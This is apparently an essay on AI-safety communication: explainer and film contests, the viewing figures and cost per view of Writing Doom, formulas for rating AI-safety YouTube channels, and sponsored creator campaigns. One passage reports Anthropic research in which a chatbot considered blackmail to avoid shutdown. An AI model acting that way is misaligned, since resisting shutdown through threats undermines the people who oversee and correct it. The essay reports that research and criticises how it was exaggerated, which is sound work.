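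The executive summaries seem to have been left to someone else. The Center listed them first among the explainers it wanted. That was probably sensible, because turning 80 good lines by different people into a case means choosing an order, removing the contradictions and writing the reasoning that connects them. This is most of the work of writing a summary from scratch.

The bounty's missing results are harder to excuse. Thomas Woodside, Dan Hendrycks and Oliver Zhang wrote the announcement for the Center for AI Safety, and Zhang made the promise about January. He later posted several issues of the Center's newsletter on LessWrong, and then the announcement of a $250,000 competition called SafeBench, but no list of winning explainers. The bounty's original funder had collapsed a few weeks before the deadline, so neglect is more likely than concealment. Even so, the winners missed out on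 some recognition, and readers missed out on a list of introductions that the Center considered good enough to use.

The Center did evaluate other programmes, including its research workshops. To estimate their value, it asked people who had run them what participants would have worked on otherwise. Zhang admitted that this was "far from a perfect process". It would also have made sense to ask what the people who used the arguments competition's list would have said without it.

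### Tracing the short arguments

The best-documented reuse is by the Center itself, which used a Shane Legg quotation from the list in its August announcement. The list worked as the organisers intended, since someone who needed a point about changing attitudes found one there. But the words were Legg's, and the people who used them had just judged the contest. Their reuse is little evidence of whether a congressional aide or a lecturer would open the spreadsheet.

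A forum member recommended the list to anyone struggling to explain AI safety, because other people had "already done most of the work for you". At least one reader therefore found it useful, but the recommendation doesn't show whether anyone used it.

Use of the winning entries by others is hard to trace because the entries are in the public domain, so nobody who uses a line has to mention the contest. Searching for the exact words would miss anyone who reworded an idea, as the organisers hoped people would. It would also find lines that may have come from elsewhere. If a minister says that you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead, the line may have come from the spreadsheet, but it more likely came from Stuart Russell's book or one of his talks.

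Some users may have contacted the Center beforehand, as it had asked, so its inbox may contain the best record of reuse. The Center could also have put a short form next to the spreadsheet, asking which argument someone had used and how the audience responded. Most people would have ignored the form, but even 20 replies would have given later users some evidence of which lines worked.

The Center's most famous sentence is its May 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. At 22 words, the statement was short enough to qualify as a one-liner in the contest, but its length and subject are not evidence that anyone took it from an entry. It attracted attention largely because of the scientists and company heads who signed it.

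### *Writing Doom* after the prize

*Writing Doom*, the film that won the 2024 grand prize, had about 507,000 YouTube views in autumn 2025. Shepherd (2026) put the total at 1.2 million in *Development time for next film project*, a funding request on Manifund, so more than half of the views came after the film's first year. Anyone who had judged the contest by its reach in the first few months would have badly underestimated it.

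The grand prize was $20,000, or about 1.7 cents per view. The table gives this figure and two less favorable ones. It is based on the assumption that the average viewer watched nine minutes, a third of the 27-minute film, for an estimated total of 10.8 million minutes.

| What counts as the cost | Amount | Cost per view | Minutes watched per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| The grand prize | $20,000 | 1.7 cents | 540 |
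| All six prizes in the contest | $70,000 | 5.8 cents | 154 |
| 40 hours' work by each of 180 entrants, valued at $20 an hour | $144,000 | 12 cents | 75 |

The second row is the fairest measure of the sponsor's spending, because the Future of Life Institute could not have known in advance which entry would do so well. It slightly undercounts the audience, since it ignores people who watched or read the other winners. It also leaves out what the institute spent on staff and publicity.

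The hours in the third row are a guess, but they show how much of the work in a contest is unpaid. The institute could choose from more than 180 works and paid most of the entrants nothing. Someone who commissions a film, by contrast, has to pay for it even if it turns out badly. Prizes therefore look cheap to a sponsor partly because the losing entrants work for free.

None of these figures shows that the money caused the views. If Shepherd would have made the film anyway, the prize added publicity at most. The institute did publicize the film by interviewing her on its podcast in November 2024, in an episode titled *Suzy Shepherd on Imagining Superintelligence and "Writing Doom"*. Its newsletter goes to more than 70,000 people, but even if every subscriber had watched the film once, that would account for only about 6% of the views.

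A view count also doesn't show who watched the film or what they thought afterwards. A worried forum member who watches it three times may add more to the count than a sceptical official who watches it once. In *Seat at the Table*, which announced the next film, Suzy Shepherd wrote that a film's effect is always hard to gauge, especially on people who know little about AI. She asked supporters to show the new film to such people and report back, because anecdotes about *Writing Doom* had been extremely helpful. A writer can learn from anecdotes which scene confused people, but the viewers who send them are probably not typical.

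*Seat at the Table* is about a girl who visits her father's AI company and meets its main system, which she imagines as a polite, clever child. The company's co-founder thinks the latest version is too dangerous to release. The Future of Life Institute helped pay for this film too, along with the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants for work on existential risk. The 2024 contest, which had 180 entrants, had in effect been an audition, and the institute could now support a film-maker it knew without holding another contest.

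Shepherd's approach has also changed. She thinks that AI stories, including her own, tend to be so gloomy that they discourage people. Visions of a wonderful future hardly move her, so she wants the next project to make preventing a disaster attractive. The 2024 judges were not asked to consider whether a frightening film would leave viewers feeling helpless.

By October 2026, two years later, her entry had 1.2 million views and was probably the most successful from the contests, but she was still looking for about $10,000 to pay for writing time on that project. Without the money, she expected corporate work to delay her by two or three months. Her other film work had done well, and she had just won a Royal Television Society award for postgraduate editing.

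The prize did help Shepherd ask for funding. Manifund uses an AI model to rate proposals, and its assessment of Shepherd cited the contest win and the number of views as a verifiable record, though it also called the new project's description vague. A prize can be useful in this way even if the winning work changes nobody's mind, because later funders have less to check.

### The other winning works

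Dr Waku credits the competition with getting Yoshua Bengio to do an interview, so the number of views is probably the wrong measure of that video's success. Bengio already gives many interviews, though, and the contest may have produced this one without adding much to what the public could learn from him.

The *Lethal Intelligence Guide* is a less clear case. Its anonymous maker had produced part of the film before the contest opened, then finished it in order to enter. The prize may have brought the work forward or simply given its maker a deadline. The film won no money, so the sponsor paid nothing for whatever encouragement the contest provided. The Future of Life Institute said it wanted to feature this and the six other honourable mentions on its website indefinitely, though that does not guarantee them an audience.

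One judge described how a class might use the discussion guide to *ZARA MARS*, but neither the guide nor the comment shows that any class has. Even a graphic novel that is ideal for schools may never reach one, because teachers need to hear about it and find several hours for it in a crowded timetable.

Karl von Wendt, a winner of the 2024 contest, writes science fiction and children's books under the name Karl Olsberg, and blogs and makes videos about AI risk in German. In 2022 he was already writing introductions to the dangers of uncontrollable AI for people outside the field, the kind of work that the explainer bounty rewarded. If he won that too, it would suggest that the two sets of judges had similar tastes, but the 2022 results are missing, so there is no way to tell from the Center whether he did.

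His case also shows that contests may mostly find people already doing the work. Dr Waku ran a YouTube channel before the competition, and Shepherd was a film-maker. A prize can still help such people by paying for another piece of work or bringing them a larger audience. But an organiser who wants more communicators should count how many entrants had never made anything about AI before, and how many of those made something after the contest.

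### What a minute of attention costs

People who fund videos about AI safety have tried to compare them more systematically. Marcus Abramovitch and Austin Chen (2025), in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, estimated how much attention various channels get for each dollar. Their unit is the quality-adjusted viewer-minute:

*views × length × share watched × Qa × Qf × Qm*

The first three terms give the total minutes watched. Qa is the value of the audience, where a random person from the world's population counts as 1. Qf is how well the video conveys an important message, compared with an average Robert Miles video. Qm runs from −1 to 1 and depends on how closely the message matches what the evaluator most wants to say. Suppose a 12-minute video has 100,000 views and people watch a third of it on average, for a total of 400,000 minutes. If Qa is 2, Qf is 0.5 and Qm is 0.8, the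 adjusted total is 320,000 minutes. If the video cost $2,000, the result is 160 adjusted minutes per dollar.

Abramovitch found that good channels achieved about 150 to 300 adjusted minutes per dollar. By comparison, a dollar would buy ten minutes if spent paying people the average global wage to watch, or about eight if spent on YouTube advertising. On unadjusted minutes, *Writing Doom* does about as well as a good channel if the whole prize pool counts as its cost, and considerably better if only the grand prize does. The comparison is loose because the film's figures do not include the three quality factors, and because Abramovitch counted production costs, including the value of the creators' time, while a prize may cover more or less than those costs.

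Professional videos can cost far more than the contests paid their winners. 80,000 Hours, a careers nonprofit, spent about $126,000 on one video for its AI in Context channel, more than six times what Shepherd won. Roughly $75,000 of that was staff time. Rational Animations had spent almost $4.4 million over several years. Drew Spartz, who runs the channel AI Species, put the total cost of all his videos at around $200,000, including a year of his own time. Some of the most cost-effective channels depended less on donors because they also earned money from advertising and sponsors, a kind of income that a one-time prize does not provide.

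The estimates are unreliable. One creator replied that Abramovitch had overstated the cost of his short videos threefold and understated the time people spent watching them by a factor of about ten. With his own figures, his score rose from 18 to 389, enough to move him from among the worst performers to above the range for good channels. He also pointed out that the estimates credited the Future of Life Institute's podcast with all 17 million views of the institute's YouTube channel, when the podcast had about a million. On average, viewers watched 12% of the length of his most popular podcasts, while the estimates assumed 33%. He had offered to help correct the data if publication could wait, and was disappointed when the offer was refused.

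Better data would fix those mistakes, but none of the formula's three quality factors measures accuracy. A video that clearly conveys a false claim to an important audience can score well if the evaluator likes the claim. A video that spends five minutes on the best objections to x-risk may score worse because its message is further from the one the evaluator wanted. The 2024 judges at least had a separate criterion for accuracy. Funders could easily add a factor for the share of a video's important claims that pass a fact-check.

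Minutes watched are also a poor measure of action. In the discussion of the estimates, a commenter said that a video by the channel Siliconversations had led people to send about 2,000 emails to their representatives by the time it had 80,000 views, or one email for every 40 views. A collaboration between Rational Animations and the campaign group ControlAI produced fewer emails, although Rational Animations is a much bigger channel. The commenter thought this was because the first video was entirely about sending emails, while other creators tend to explain AI risk and leave a link underneath. Emails are easier to count than changes of opinion, but these probably came from viewers who were already worried.

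### Paying creators directly

Sponsors have since put far more money into creators who already have an audience. *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026), a Washington Post report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer, shows why. The videos on ControlAI's own channel got just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and 2026. One paid collaboration with a YouTuber got 1.6 million, and an episode of the science programme SciShow that ControlAI sponsored got 1.8 million. A sponsor who hires a popular creator can be fairly confident of reaching that many people, while an amateur who wins a contest would need luck. Comparing the cost per view with that of *Writing Doom* would require knowing the creators' fees.

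The Future of Life Institute has also moved toward grants. By April 2026 it had funded 30 projects through a digital media accelerator launched in 2025, and it planned to spend $100,000 a month. At that rate, it would spend the equivalent of its 2024 contest's total prize money in about three weeks. Grants let creators plan several videos and pay their bills while they work, but the institute must choose whom to fund before it sees the finished work, a risk that prizes avoid.

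Others offer training as well as money. The Frame Fellowship brought together about a dozen experienced creators for eight weeks and required them to devote 60% of their output during the program to AI's effects on society, which could include effects on jobs as well as catastrophe. One fellow, Janet Oganah, has an audience that is about 70% women and includes many people from the African diaspora. She thought they might not otherwise hear from this part of the AI world, and they have much less connection to LessWrong than most people who enter contests advertised there. Mox's *A fellowship for AI safety video creators* proposed a three-month version for 20 people and justified it with an estimate of about 120 viewer-minutes per dollar. That estimate comes from creators who had already succeeded, so 20 beginners would probably do worse.

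Direct payment does not remove the temptation to exaggerate. Spartz told the Frame fellows about a video on an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot considered blackmail to avoid a shutdown. The video flopped until he changed "blackmail" in the title to "murder", after which it reached ten million views. The new title came from a detail in Anthropic's own paper, but he had picked the most alarming detail in a long document, and it gave viewers a poor idea of what the experiment mostly found.

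Huxiu's Chinese-language commentary *谁在给我们制造 AI 焦虑* ("Who Is Making Us Anxious About AI", 2026) complained that headlines and short videos about Anthropic's blackmail research repeated a 96% blackmail rate but left out that the researchers had deliberately closed off every acceptable alternative. A contest with fact-checkers might have caught the omission. When a creator publishes directly, viewers have to make the correction after most people have already seen the video.

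Paid creators also don't have to share their sponsors' beliefs. Hank Green, whose SciShow episode ControlAI sponsored, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that he leaned towards thinking it "silly to think AI would kill us". He said he wanted his audience to hear a variety of views, and he had also interviewed critics of AI hype. This is reassuring about his independence, but viewers who trust him may take the sponsored episode as a sign that he finds the danger more plausible than he does. Contest entrants can also argue for views they don't hold, but few of them have millions of people relying on their judgement.

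The physicist and YouTuber Sabine Hossenfelder described a less open arrangement in September 2026. According to Huxiu, a lobbying firm that would not name its client offered her a large fee to warn that AI would destroy humanity. The firm had already written the script, chosen the papers she should cite and decided how frightened she should look. She refused, and said that creators disclose very few such deals. Her account is the only evidence for the offer and does not show which organisation was behind it, so it would be unfair to attribute the offer to any of the groups that ran the contests.

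The same article reported that the Future of Life Institute had put $8 million into a campaign for AI regulation, with advertisements in important states. In one, a mother talked about her child's suicide. On its recruitment page, the campaign Protect What's Human sought builders, teachers, parents, musicians and veterans to make videos. The $8 million is more than 100 times the prize money for *Superintelligence Imagined*. By 2026 the contests had become a very small part of the effort to influence public opinion on AI.

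Opponents of strict AI regulation were also paying for content. Huxiu put the price of an optimistic post for one such group, Build American AI, at $5,000, two and a half times what the Center for AI Safety had paid for a winning explainer. In a November 2026 investigation, *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?*, Model Republic found more than 80 influencers on X who had probably been paid to promote articles favourable to the AI industry, some of which attacked "AI doomers". Most of their posts did not mention a sponsor. Model Republic is connected to The Midas Project, a group critical of AI companies, so it had more reason to look for undisclosed payments among the industry's supporters than among its critics.
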